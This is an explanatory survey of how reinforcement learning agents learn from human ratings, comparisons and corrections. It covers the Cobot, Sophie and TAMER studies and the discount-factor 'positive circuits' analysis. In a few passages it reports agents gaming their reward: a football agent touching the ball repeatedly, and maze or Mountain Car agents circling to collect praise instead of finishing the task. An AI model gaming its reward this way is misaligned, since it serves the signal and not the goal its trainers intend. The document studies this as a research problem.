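# Learning from human feedback in reinforcement learning: ratings, comparisons and corrections

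## How a person can teach a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Since about 2000, researchers have also let people take part. A person watches the agent work and reacts, for instance by pressing a button for "good" or "bad", picking the better of two attempts, or telling the agent to steer a little further left. How much the agent learns depends on what kind of reaction the person can give and how reliable those reactions are.

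### The learning problem

A standard small task makes the terms concrete. In the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, a simulated exercise for testing learning algorithms, a rod hangs from a pivot and a motor twists it with a torque between −2 and 2, where positive values push counter-clockwise. The agent has to swing the rod upright and hold it there. At each of 200 time steps it reads the *state* (the position of the rod's tip and the speed of rotation) and picks an *action* (the torque). The task then returns an *environment reward*, for which its programmers chose this formula:

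r = −(θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 u²)

Here θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω is the angular velocity and u is the torque. The best possible reward is 0, for a rod that stands upright and still with the motor off, and the worst is about −16.3. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

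Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent gains by being quick. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, which would make the agent fail at the pendulum task. Suppose the rod swings counter-clockwise through its lowest point at 1 radian per second, and the agent applies a torque of 0.5 when 1.5 would have been best. The reward for that step is −9.970 with a torque of 0.5 and −9.972 with 1.5, because the formula penalizes torque. The better torque raises the reward only later, when the rod swings higher, so an agent with γ = 0 would always leave the motor off.

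What matters, then, is the *action value*, Q(s, a): the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from there on. Subtract V(s), the total that the current policy achieves on average from that state, and the result is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

As an invented example, if V is −400 and Q is −370 for a torque of 1.5 and −410 for a torque of 0.5, the two torques have advantages of +30 and −10. Advantages change as the agent learns. Once the agent always applies 1.5 in this state, V rises to −370 and the advantage of 1.5 falls to zero, even though its Q is still −370.

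The agent has to estimate these values from experience, and it gets experience of a torque only by trying it. So it must sometimes depart from the action that currently looks best, for example by adding random noise to the torque. This is called *exploration*. Many of the algorithms that learn from people build on an *actor-critic* arrangement, in which the agent learns both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of values (the critic). When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm changes the actor to make that action more likely, and when it turns out worse, less likely.

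### Why researchers turned to people

One reason to have a person teach the agent is that rewards are hard to write down. A formula can measure how upright a rod is, but not whether a kitchen is tidied the way its owner likes. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) says that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. A reward that looks sensible can also teach the wrong behavior. In an example of Murphy's, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. Rewarding only the final success avoids this problem, but then the agent gets zero for nearly everything it does and has little to learn from.

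The other reason is that reinforcement learning takes a lot of data. An agent may need millions of samples to learn a video game, according to Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. A million steps on the pendulum amount to 5,000 attempts, which are harmless in simulation but often infeasible on a physical robot. By contrast, Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019) observe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* that people often do decently at a new problem on the first try, though their precision and reaction time limit how good they finally become.

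The design depends on why the agent needs a person's help. If no reward exists, the agent has only the person's signals to learn from. If a reward exists but learning is slow, the signals can supplement it, and the agent may later use the reward to correct the person's mistakes. PPMP, a method by Scholten and colleagues, takes this second approach.

### What the person can send

In the earlier example, the rod is at its lowest point and the motor applies 0.5, when 1.5 would have been best. A person who sees that the push is too weak can tell the agent so in several ways.

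The least demanding kind of teaching is *evaluative feedback*, a judgement of what the agent did. The person presses "bad", which the program stores as −1, or gives a score. The agent learns that a push of 0.5 was a poor choice in this state, but it still has to find out by trying whether to push harder or push the other way. Zhang and colleagues note that the trainer must judge the behaviour accurately but need not be an expert at performing the task. The meaning of "bad" depends on what the person compares the action with. If the agent moves from 0.5 to 1.0, a person who has the ideal in mind will say "bad" again, while a person who compares the push with the agent's earlier ones will say "good". An algorithm has to assume either that the feedback is a fixed label on the action, as in the first case, or that it resembles an advantage, as in the second.

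In a *preference comparison*, the person watches two pieces of behaviour, often clips of a second or two, and says which is better. If the rod climbs higher in the clip where the motor applied a torque of 1.5, the person picks that clip. A common next step is to fit a reward function that gives preferred clips a higher total reward than rejected ones, and then train the agent on it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each clip contains many torques, and a single choice doesn't show which of them made the difference, so it takes many comparisons to separate their effects.

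*Corrective feedback* concerns the action itself and says how it should change. In *binary corrective feedback* the person sends only a direction. For an action with n dimensions the signal is

h = (h₁, …, hₙ), with each hᵢ equal to −1, 0 or +1

where +1 means that this dimension of the action should have been larger, −1 that it should have been smaller, and 0 that the person advised no correction. There are three values but only two signals that a person can actively give, "more" and "less", hence "binary". The pendulum has a single action dimension, so the person sends h = +1. A simulated racing car used by Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, has three: steering, acceleration and brake. There the command "forward" stands for (0, +1, −1), meaning the same steering, more acceleration and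 less brake.

The agent learns from h = +1 that the best torque lies between 0.5 and 2, which rules out five-eighths of the range. The signal does not specify how far to move, so the algorithm has to supply a step size. With a step of 0.4, the new target is 0.9. If the person keeps sending +1, the agent moves to 1.3 and then 1.7, where a careful teacher would answer −1. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) argues against turning a correction into one exact target and proposes treating it as defining a set of desirable actions.

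"More" means a larger number, which is not always a stronger push. If the motor were applying −1, a clockwise push, then h = +1 would mean a torque closer to zero, and so a gentler push. A hurried teacher could easily get this backwards. The signal also works only for actions that have an order, which "jump" and "open the door" do not.

A lack of feedback is also hard to interpret. A zero may mean that the person is content, thinks 1.4 is close enough to 1.5, or has looked away. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that people volunteer from feedback that the system requests, and note that an algorithm may treat a lack of response as agreement. People normally volunteer binary corrections, so most time steps have a zero whose meaning is unclear.

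In a *takeover* the person takes the controls, sets the torque to 1.5 and perhaps steers for the next dozen steps before handing back. Each step gives the agent a state and a full action to imitate. With a robot arm, the person may take over by physically changing its motion. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) explains that methods for learning from such corrections assume the changed motion serves the task better than the robot's own. Many papers call a takeover an "intervention", but Zhang and colleagues use that word for a supervisor blocking a catastrophic action, which is weaker feedback because it tells the agent only what not to do.

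The most extensive form of teaching is a *full demonstration*, in which the person performs the entire swing-up, up to 200 torques in a row, while the agent records every state and action. The agent can then copy the recorded choices directly, or estimate the reward the person seems to have been pursuing and learn from that. However, the person must be able to do the task, and some tasks are too hard for people to do well.

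*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a trade-off in which evaluative feedback leaves more to the agent's own exploration, while corrections and demonstrations convey the policy more directly but depend more on human supervision. Binary correction is a compromise, because the person has to know the direction of the mistake but not its size. An onlooker who could not have named 1.5 may still see that the push was too weak.

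### Words and names that collide

In paper abstracts, "binary feedback" often means evaluative feedback rather than corrections such as "more" and "less". *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024), for example, uses the term for positive and negative judgements of an action. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) had already found that authors use "feedback" alone sometimes for evaluations and sometimes for corrections. Both kinds of signal also commonly take the values −1, 0 and +1. A torque of 0.5 is too low, so the right evaluation is −1 ("bad") and the right correction is +1 ("more"). A torque of 1.9 is too high, so both are −1.

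Two unrelated algorithms are called COACH. In 2015 Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar introduced COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, which learns from "more" and "less". *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, which learns from "good" and "bad". The labels corrective COACH and convergent COACH distinguish them. Each has a neural-network successor called Deep COACH. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues' version extends corrective COACH and is also called D-COACH, the less ambiguous name. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extends convergent COACH, as does CANDERE-COACH.

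### Five questions about the teacher

All of these signals come from people, who make mistakes. Li and colleagues mention limited expertise, cognitive load, availability and distraction among the causes. A teacher can be reliable in some respects and not in others.

A teacher's error rate is the share of their signals that are wrong, such as "less" at a torque of 0.5 when the correct torque is higher. Measuring it requires knowing the right answer, which nobody has written down for most tasks worth teaching.

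Human feedback may be inconsistent. The same person may react differently to the same torque in the same state on two occasions, and two people may disagree. We should expect some inconsistency in evaluations, because a person's judgment can depend on how well the agent was doing before. In principle, this does not affect the direction of a correction, such as increasing the torque from 0.5 to 1.5.

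Human feedback typically comes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Their robot makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it makes between 6 and 24 more decisions before the feedback arrives. Working out which decision the feedback refers to is the problem of *credit assignment*. A delay can make correct feedback wrong. For example, "more" is right as the rod passes its lowest point, but by the time it arrives the rod may be swinging back and need a push the other way.

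Random mistakes in a teacher's feedback tend to cancel out, but consistent bias does not. If a teacher is wrong 20% of the time at random, about 80 of 100 corrections in one state point the right way, so the majority is correct. If the teacher misreads that state and always says "less" when the answer should be "more", all 100 corrections are wrong, and collecting more of them only reinforces the mistake.

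People get tired or bored of giving feedback, and some stop because they think the job is done. An algorithm that needs a correction every few seconds for an hour therefore requires quite a different effort from the teacher than one that can store a few dozen corrections and reuse them.

Many experiments replace the person with a *simulated teacher*, also called an oracle or scripted teacher. For binary corrections this is usually a program that compares the agent's action with that of an already trained policy and sends the sign of the difference:

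h = sign(a_teacher − a_agent)

The experimenter can then reverse a chosen share of the signals at random to imitate human error. This makes runs repeatable and gives exact control over the error rate. It also fixes most of the teacher's other properties by assumption, because the program's feedback is never late, has no systematic errors unless the trained policy has them, and worsens with fatigue only if someone programs it to. An algorithm that copes with 20% random errors from a program may still fail with a person who is wrong less often, if that person's mistakes all occur in the same kind of situation.

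## Human approval used directly as reward, 2000 to 2008

The simplest way for a person to teach a reinforcement learning agent is to send the reward themselves. A standard algorithm already searches for actions that earn high reward, so the programmer only needs to add one button that sends +1 and another that sends −1. Around 2000, several groups trained robots, virtual pets and game characters this way. The method assumes that people give reward much as a program would, responding to what the agent has just done and applying the same standard throughout training. Two experiments, one in an online chat community and the other in a simulated kitchen, showed that people don't reliably do either.

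### Cobot in the Living Room

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) describe an agent that learned from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world that opened in 1990. Users there move their characters between rooms, talk, and type verbs such as "hug" or "comfort" to act on one another. Cobot had been in LambdaMOO's busy Living Room since September 1999, and people liked it because it could answer questions about who talked to whom. In May 2000 its designers gave it nine actions to take on its own initiative, and it chose one every few minutes. It could stay silent, raise a topic of conversation (in four ways), comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or start a "roll call" (in two ways). A roll call is a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in.

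Users taught Cobot with two new verbs, "reward" and "punish", which sent a positive or a negative number. The designers also treated some verbs people already typed at Cobot as feedback, so a hug was a weak reward and a spanking a weak punishment. The algorithm credited each signal to Cobot's most recent learned action and passed some credit back to earlier ones.

The Living Room usually held between five and twenty people with different preferences. The designers therefore gave each user a separate learner to estimate what that user liked, and Cobot drew its actions from a mixture of the learners for whoever was present. A single shared learner would have had to discover that it mattered who was present from fewer than 700 signals a month, and the most active users would have dominated it.

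Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions of this kind. A total of 254 users responded to 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. The average reward fell over those five months.

Cobot had learned clear preferences wherever users expressed them, even though its average reward fell, which in most reinforcement learning experiments means that the agent is failing to learn. User M kept rewarding roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M chose a roll call with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 for a random choice among the nine actions. For User S, who liked comments on the mood of the room, the probability of such a comment rose to 0.38 from a chance level of 0.11. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards these preferences when M or S entered the room and shifted back when they left.

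Isbell and colleagues offer two reasons for the fall. The first is that users got bored. LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, and a routine that amused them when it was new could irritate them a few months later, so the same action earned less reward over time. The second is that satisfied users saw no need to keep praising Cobot once it behaved as they wished, or to punish the occasional lapse. M and S both responded less often as Cobot's behaviour came to match what they had been rewarding. The total volume of feedback, counting rewards and punishments alike, also fell, which suggests that users had not simply grown angrier, since more punishments should have kept the total up.

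The data cannot distinguish users who fell silent because they were content from those who were bored, and the researchers concede that changes in users' tastes are hard to quantify. The match between M's past rewards and Cobot's policy shows that the algorithm fitted the signals, but it doesn't prove that M enjoyed the result. Under either explanation, counting silence as a reward of zero causes a problem. If an action earns +1 while the user is still teaching and 0 once the user is content, the algorithm lowers its estimate of the action because the agent has got it right. The pendulum's reward formula, by contrast, gives the same reward for an upright rod at the last time step as at the first.

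The amount of feedback also varied widely from person to person. Of the 254 people, 218 gave 20 signals or fewer and 15 gave 50 or more. User M alone responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of the total. For most of the others, Cobot's policy stayed close to random, either because they gave too little feedback to reveal a preference or because they had no consistent one. A few people's preferences depended on the situation. User O, for example, especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several.

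Some signals went to the wrong action. Cobot still had its older abilities, which feedback did not change. It hugged people back, answered their questions and made conversation. In *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) explain that Cobot never announced which of its actions were the learned ones. A user who enjoyed one of its older replies might type "reward", and the algorithm would credit the most recent learned action instead. The researchers call such rewards "erroneous" and treat them as noise, although the user in this example did like the reply. They do not report how many there were.

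### Eighteen people teach a robot to bake

LambdaMOO was public, and nobody could rerun five months of it under different conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) studied the question in the laboratory by asking 18 people to play a computer game in which Sophie, a simulated robot, had to learn to bake a cake. Sophie could turn left or right between a shelf, a table and an oven, and could pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To bake the cake, it had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. One successful sequence takes 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each.

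Players sent rewards by dragging the mouse. Dragging up made a green bar, for a reward of up to 1, and dragging down made a red bar, for a negative reward of down to −1. Players could also click on an object first to show that the message was about that object. The algorithm ignored these clicks, which the experimenters had included only to see how people would use them. The written instructions called all of these messages feedback and said that players could not tell Sophie what to do.

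The program also added its own rewards. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), which gives the fullest account of the project, lists a penalty of 0.04 for every state short of the goal and a penalty of 1 for a disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven. Sophie started again after a disaster or a finished cake.

Sophie learned by *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of action values and updates one entry after each action:

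Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state Sophie was in, a is the action it took, s′ is the state it reached and r is the reward it received. The term with "max" is the table's value for the best action available in s′. The part in square brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to add to the old estimate. Thomaz and colleagues used α = 0.3 and a discount factor γ = 0.75. Because of the "max", the table estimates an action's value if the agent chooses the best action from then on, not if it follows its current policy.

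Seventeen of the 18 players succeeded in teaching Sophie the task. What they did with the rewards, however, was not what the update assumes. (A software fault interrupted four sessions, so some of the analyses cover only 13 people.)

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still performing badly, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that Sophie was earning more praise as it improved. Several players said in interviews that they thought praise would work better. They may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a child, or they may have given up on punishment because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it and so appears to ignore it. According to MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a 2008 journal article by Thomaz and Breazeal, the balance evened out in a later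 version of the game that let players reward the robot itself separately from its surroundings. That result favours the encouragement explanation. Encouragement distorts learning, because a player who sends +0.3 after a useless action raises the value of that action in the table.

Players also rewarded actions that Sophie had not yet taken. In the clearest case, 15 of the 18 players sent at least one positive message about the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf and Sophie was facing it. Sophie had done nothing there to deserve praise, so the researchers read these messages as "use this next". For eight players, fewer than half of the messages about objects were about the object Sophie had last used.

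The Q-learning update turns such a message into something quite different. Suppose Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf, and the player clicks on the bowl and sends +1. If every value in the table is still zero, and leaving aside the small built-in penalty, the new value of putting down the spoon is

0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

and the value of picking up the bowl is still zero. The player asked for the bowl, and Sophie learned to put down spoons.

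The figure of 15 out of 18 probably overstates how often people do this spontaneously. A button for pointing at objects encourages people to point at the one they want, and some players said afterwards that they had never understood what these messages did. Many tried them early on, then stopped after noticing that clicking on an object made no difference.

The number of ordinary rewards per action, by contrast, rose over the first three quarters of training, although Cobot had led the researchers to expect a decline. It averaged 0.77 over whole sessions. Players told the interviewers that they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. Many described Sophie as learning in sudden stages. A Q-learning agent looks this way from outside because it explores more or less at random and shows what it has learned only when it restarts the task. The delay is a problem because Q-learning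 benefits more from rewards early in training than late in training.

People rewarded Cobot less and less over time but Sophie more and more, which may be due to differences between the two settings. The Sophie sessions lasted perhaps half an hour and had a definite goal, and players earned more money if the robot could bake at the end. Cobot's users had no set goal and no reason to continue once they were content. In both settings, people seem to have put effort in where they thought it would change something. This is sensible teaching, but it means that the amount of reward depends on the teacher's beliefs about the learner as well as on the learner's behaviour.

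### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave people a way to suggest what the agent should do next in a second paper whose title also begins *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. In their new version of the game, the left mouse button still sent rewards, and the right button drew a yellow square around an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action. If the person drew a square in that time, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved the object. Otherwise it chose by its table of values as before. The guidance changed only which actions Sophie tried. Sophie still learned from the rewards that followed, and the Q-learning update did not use the guidance.

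Eleven people played with the guidance channel and 17 without it. The figures below are averages per player, as Thomaz reports them.

| | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 |
| Attempts that ended in disaster | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

All four differences were statistically significant, though the tests were one-tailed and could detect only an improvement. The saving came from reduced exploration. With guidance, Sophie visited half as many states and spent more of its time (72% against 60%) in states on a reasonably short route to a cake.

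Thomaz also trained 20 agents herself on a shortened task, ten with guidance and ten without, rewarding or punishing every action. Guidance reduced the number of actions she needed by 39%, from 151.5 to 92.6. The reduction was 55% for the ordinary players, but their task was different, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, even a teacher who knew the algorithm and gave feedback on every action benefited from being able to point.

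The size of the effect is uncertain because only twenty-eight people took part, and they all taught the same task. The pause before each action also gave players extra time to think, which may have helped by itself. The yellow square is sometimes close to a command. When Sophie stands at the shelf with nothing in its hands, the only action that involves the bowl is picking it up, so a player who points at the bowl has chosen the action. Part of the gain therefore comes from letting players choose some actions, which players who could only give rewards could not do.

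Guidance also depends on the teacher knowing when the agent needs it. In another version, Sophie looked back and forth between the objects it was considering before it acted, and looked for longer when more options had equal value. Thomaz found that players who could see this gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when it was not, even though their instructions were unchanged.

Players may also use punishment to guide Sophie's next action. A red bar after Sophie picks up the wrong object may mean both "that was bad" and "put it back". Thomaz tested this with 97 people who played a shortened game online, each randomly assigned to one of two versions. In one version, punishment changed the table of values in the usual way. In the other, a reward below −0.25 also made Sophie reverse its last action if it could, for instance by putting down an object it had just picked up. Players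 of the second version had 37% fewer disasters, averaging 4.4 instead of 6.9. They also needed 12% fewer actions in total, but that difference could be due to chance. The punishments therefore contained usable information about what to do next, which mainly helped Sophie avoid disasters.

### When a wrong signal is a correct message

Under the usual definition of an error rate, many of the Sophie players' signals would count as wrong. A reward given after Sophie puts down a spoon is an error if putting it down achieved nothing, but the same signal is correct if it is read as a request for the bowl. The player is equally reliable under both readings, and only the experimenter's assumption about what the signal refers to has changed. Cobot's misdirected rewards were similar, since the users were right about what they liked but the program could not tell which behaviour they meant.

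Collecting more signals will not cancel out the bias of a player who always asks for the next object, because that bias is consistent. The remedy in the kitchen game was to change what people could say and how the algorithm interpreted it. Later researchers took several approaches, such as learning a model that predicts the trainer's approval instead of treating each signal as reward. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a system that accepts feedback on what a robot is about to do, so that a person can object before any harm occurs.

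A teacher can direct the learner by pointing at an object in a kitchen with five objects and a handful of actions for each. The pendulum task has nothing to click on, and every action is a torque, so a teacher who wants to direct the learner there can signal "more" or "less" instead.

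## Predicting the trainer's approval: TAMER and its successors, 2008 to 2018

A programmed reward usually reflects a single moment, so the agent has to learn from experience which actions lead to more reward later. A person watching the pendulum can see that a harder push now will swing the rod higher, and can approve of the push at once. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, then at the University of Texas at Austin, based a method on this difference, called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), and presented a first version in 2008. Knox and Stone (2009) described the full method in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* and tested it on two tasks.

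### Approval as a label

If the trainer has already taken the future into account, the agent does not need to add up later signals. It can treat each signal as a label on what it has just done and fit a model to the labels. This is *supervised learning*, the technique by which a program learns to sort photographs from labelled examples. The model, written Ĥ(s, a), predicts how strongly the trainer would approve of action a in state s, and the agent picks the action with the highest prediction:

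a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

TAMER in effect sets the discount factor γ to 0, so it ignores future rewards. This fails with the pendulum's programmed reward, but a human trainer already considers the later benefit of a push when giving feedback.

The agent behaves correctly as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in the same order as H(s, a), the approval the trainer would really give, even if the predictions differ in size from the trainer's signals. This makes the problem easier, since a few dozen signals may be enough to rank actions long before the model can predict exact values. The model also generalizes to states in which the trainer has never given feedback, which Sophie's table of values could not do.

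The agent repeats the following loop at every time step:

1. It adds up the signals that have arrived since the last step and calls the total h.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the model's prediction for the previous action and corrects the model by a fraction of the difference.
3. It reads the new state.
4. It predicts the approval for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

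The simplest model is a table with one entry for each state and action. Suppose the entry for an action is 0.2, the trainer sends −1, and the agent corrects a tenth of the error. The new entry is 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.2) = 0.08. If another action in that state has an entry of 0.1, the agent will try it next time. Knox and Stone found that TAMER needed no random exploration on their tasks, because a trainer who keeps punishing bad actions pushes the agent to try new ones. It would need some random exploration if there were a good action the trainer did not know about.

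When h is zero, the agent skips the second step and leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have looked away. The agent therefore keeps behaving as it was last trained to, and TAMER avoids Cobot's problem with silence.

TAMER still has two weaknesses. It always attaches feedback to past actions, so a player who praised the bowl before Sophie picked it up would have taught Sophie to repeat its previous action, such as putting down a spoon. It also treats approval as a property of the action. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so they recommended models that can adapt to those changes. MacGlashan and colleagues later built convergent COACH on the assumption that feedback depends on the agent's current policy.

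An agent can easily compare every available action when there are only three or four. The pendulum's torque can take any value between −2 and 2, so the agent needs another way to find the best value. Vien and Ertel extended TAMER to such tasks in 2012 with an actor-critic algorithm.

### Which action did the trainer mean?

In a slow task the latest action is a good guess. In a fast one the agent has already moved on by the time a finger reaches the key. Knox and Stone assume that each signal refers to a single action and divide the credit among recent ones according to how likely each is to be the target. If f is the probability density of the trainer's reaction delay, and a time step began tᵢ seconds ago and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds ago, its credit is

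cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

For one of their tasks, they assumed that the delay was always between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value in that range equally likely. The density is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 per second inside that window and zero outside it. With time steps of 0.15 seconds and a signal that arrives just as a step ends, the credits are as follows.

| Time step | When it took place | Part inside the window | Credit |
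|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s ago | none | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 s ago | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1, and the latest action gets none because nobody could have reacted to it yet. The agent uses the credits as weights to average the descriptions of the four steps, predicts one signal from that average, and uses the prediction error to correct the model.

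This spreads the error without removing it, since the trainer meant at most one of the three credited actions. Over many signals, the right action should receive credit more consistently than the actions around it. The method also depends on the assumed delays. If a trainer takes 0.8 seconds to respond, the top of the range that MacGlashan and colleagues give, the intended action falls outside the window and all the credit goes to later actions.

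### Tetris and Mountain Car

The slow task was the computer game Tetris, in which the player stacks falling pieces to complete and clear horizontal lines. For each action, the agent chose the final position of a piece, and it took less than one action per second. Nine people each trained an agent, pressing one key to approve and another to disapprove. After each person had done two practice runs, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Other programs that learned after every move did worse. When Knox and Stone tried Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it reached about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games.

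Policy-search methods, which test whole strategies over many games, eventually did far better. One published in 2004 reached 586,103 lines per game but needed 3,000 games, and another published in 2006 reached 348,895 but needed 5,000. Neither had learned anything by game 500. The figure of three games also excludes the two practice runs in which the trainers learned to teach.

An agent that learns only from approval stops improving when its trainer is satisfied or gives up. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not make the agent any better. Better play was possible in Tetris, but they may have been right that their agent could not learn it from them, because its model was a simple weighted sum of features of the board.

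The fast task was Mountain Car, in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up speed. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, which is why it needed the credit calculation described above. Knox and Stone compared agents trained by nineteen people with two Sarsa(λ) agents, one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over twenty. On average, the human-trained agents beat the one tuned for three attempts throughout, and beat the one tuned for twenty for about five attempts, after which it caught up.

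Agents taught by the best five trainers consistently beat both Sarsa(λ) agents, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the Sarsa(λ) agent tuned for twenty attempts. Part of that gap is luck, since the researchers chose the two groups by their results. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, so technical knowledge does not explain the gap.

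### Positive circuits

With γ = 0, the trainer has to judge the agent's behaviour move by move. An agent that looked further ahead could, in principle, learn from approval where the goal is and find its own way there. Yet researchers who used human reward had all chosen fairly low discount factors, such as 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for Sophie, whereas 0.9 or more is usual with programmed rewards. Knox and Stone pointed out this pattern in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) and offered an explanation, which they called the *positive circuits* problem.

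The problem starts with the bias towards praise that Thomaz and colleagues had seen in Sophie's players. Knox and Stone looked for it in 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave mostly praise.

Suppose an agent stands one step from the goal of a maze. The trainer sends +1 for every step towards the goal and lets a step away pass in silence, which counts as 0 in this example. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the attempt. Stepping back and forth forever earns

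0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + 0 + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.5 this comes to 0.67, so the agent goes to the goal. With γ = 0.99 it comes to 49.7, so the agent paces back and forth to collect praise. With γ = 1 the sum is infinite, and no finite reward at the goal can exceed it. The trainer could break the loop by sending −1 for each step back, which would reduce the value of pacing to about −0.5. But that requires as much punishment as praise, and most people do not teach that way unprompted.

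In the first test, Knox and Stone took the approval models from the nineteen Mountain Car trainers, treated each model's predictions as rewards, and trained new agents on them with different discount factors. All nineteen agents ended with the worst possible score when γ = 1, and eighteen did when γ = 0.99. These agents still collected more predicted approval than agents with γ = 0, and the five that the researchers watched were driving in circuits. However, the trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, and might have taught an agent with a higher γ differently.

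So the second test used 42 live trainers, recruited online, who taught a simulated robot to cross a 30-cell maze whose shortest route took 19 steps. The robot's discount factor was 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, with seven to ten trainers for each. Unlike in the original TAMER, a step without feedback counted as zero. Fewer trainers succeeded at higher discount factors, and the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006). Of the 42 approval models, 35 had at least one loop with positive total predicted approval.

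The trainers did adapt. All ten with γ = 0 gave mostly praise, while most of those with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave mostly punishment. One trainer, whose robot had γ = 0.9, said that the reward key got little response and "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." People can therefore drop their habitual bias towards praise when they see it fail, though many didn't drop it soon enough.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested a remedy that doesn't require people to change how they give rewards. They made the task *continuing*, meaning that when the robot reached the goal, the program moved it back to the start and treated the move as an ordinary step. The robot could therefore keep earning praise after reaching the goal. In the example above, an agent with γ = 0.99 that earns +1 at every step as it repeats the route can expect a discounted total of 1 /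 (1 − 0.99) = 100, twice what it gets from pacing.

In a new experiment with 107 trainers, success rates were then similar for all discount factors (γ) below 1. The most far-sighted of these robots, with γ = 0.99, had also learned something about the goal itself. Of the 19 successfully taught with this value, 18 could reach the goal from each of ten cells off the usual route. When the researchers blocked the route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

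The remedy worked in a maze small enough for the robot to recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, programs have to concentrate their calculations on situations close to the current one. When Knox and Stone imposed this restriction, the robots took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, instead of 93. They attribute the delay to praise raising the value of familiar cells while unvisited cells stay at zero, so the robot tends to stay where it has been. They still recommend low discount factors for practical use.

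### Adding the environment reward

Where a programmed reward exists, it can correct the trainer's mistakes. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human feedback as flawed but much more informative than programmed reward, which is flawless because it defines success. They tested eight ways of using an already trained approval model to help a Sarsa(λ) agent, and several worked better than learning from either source alone.

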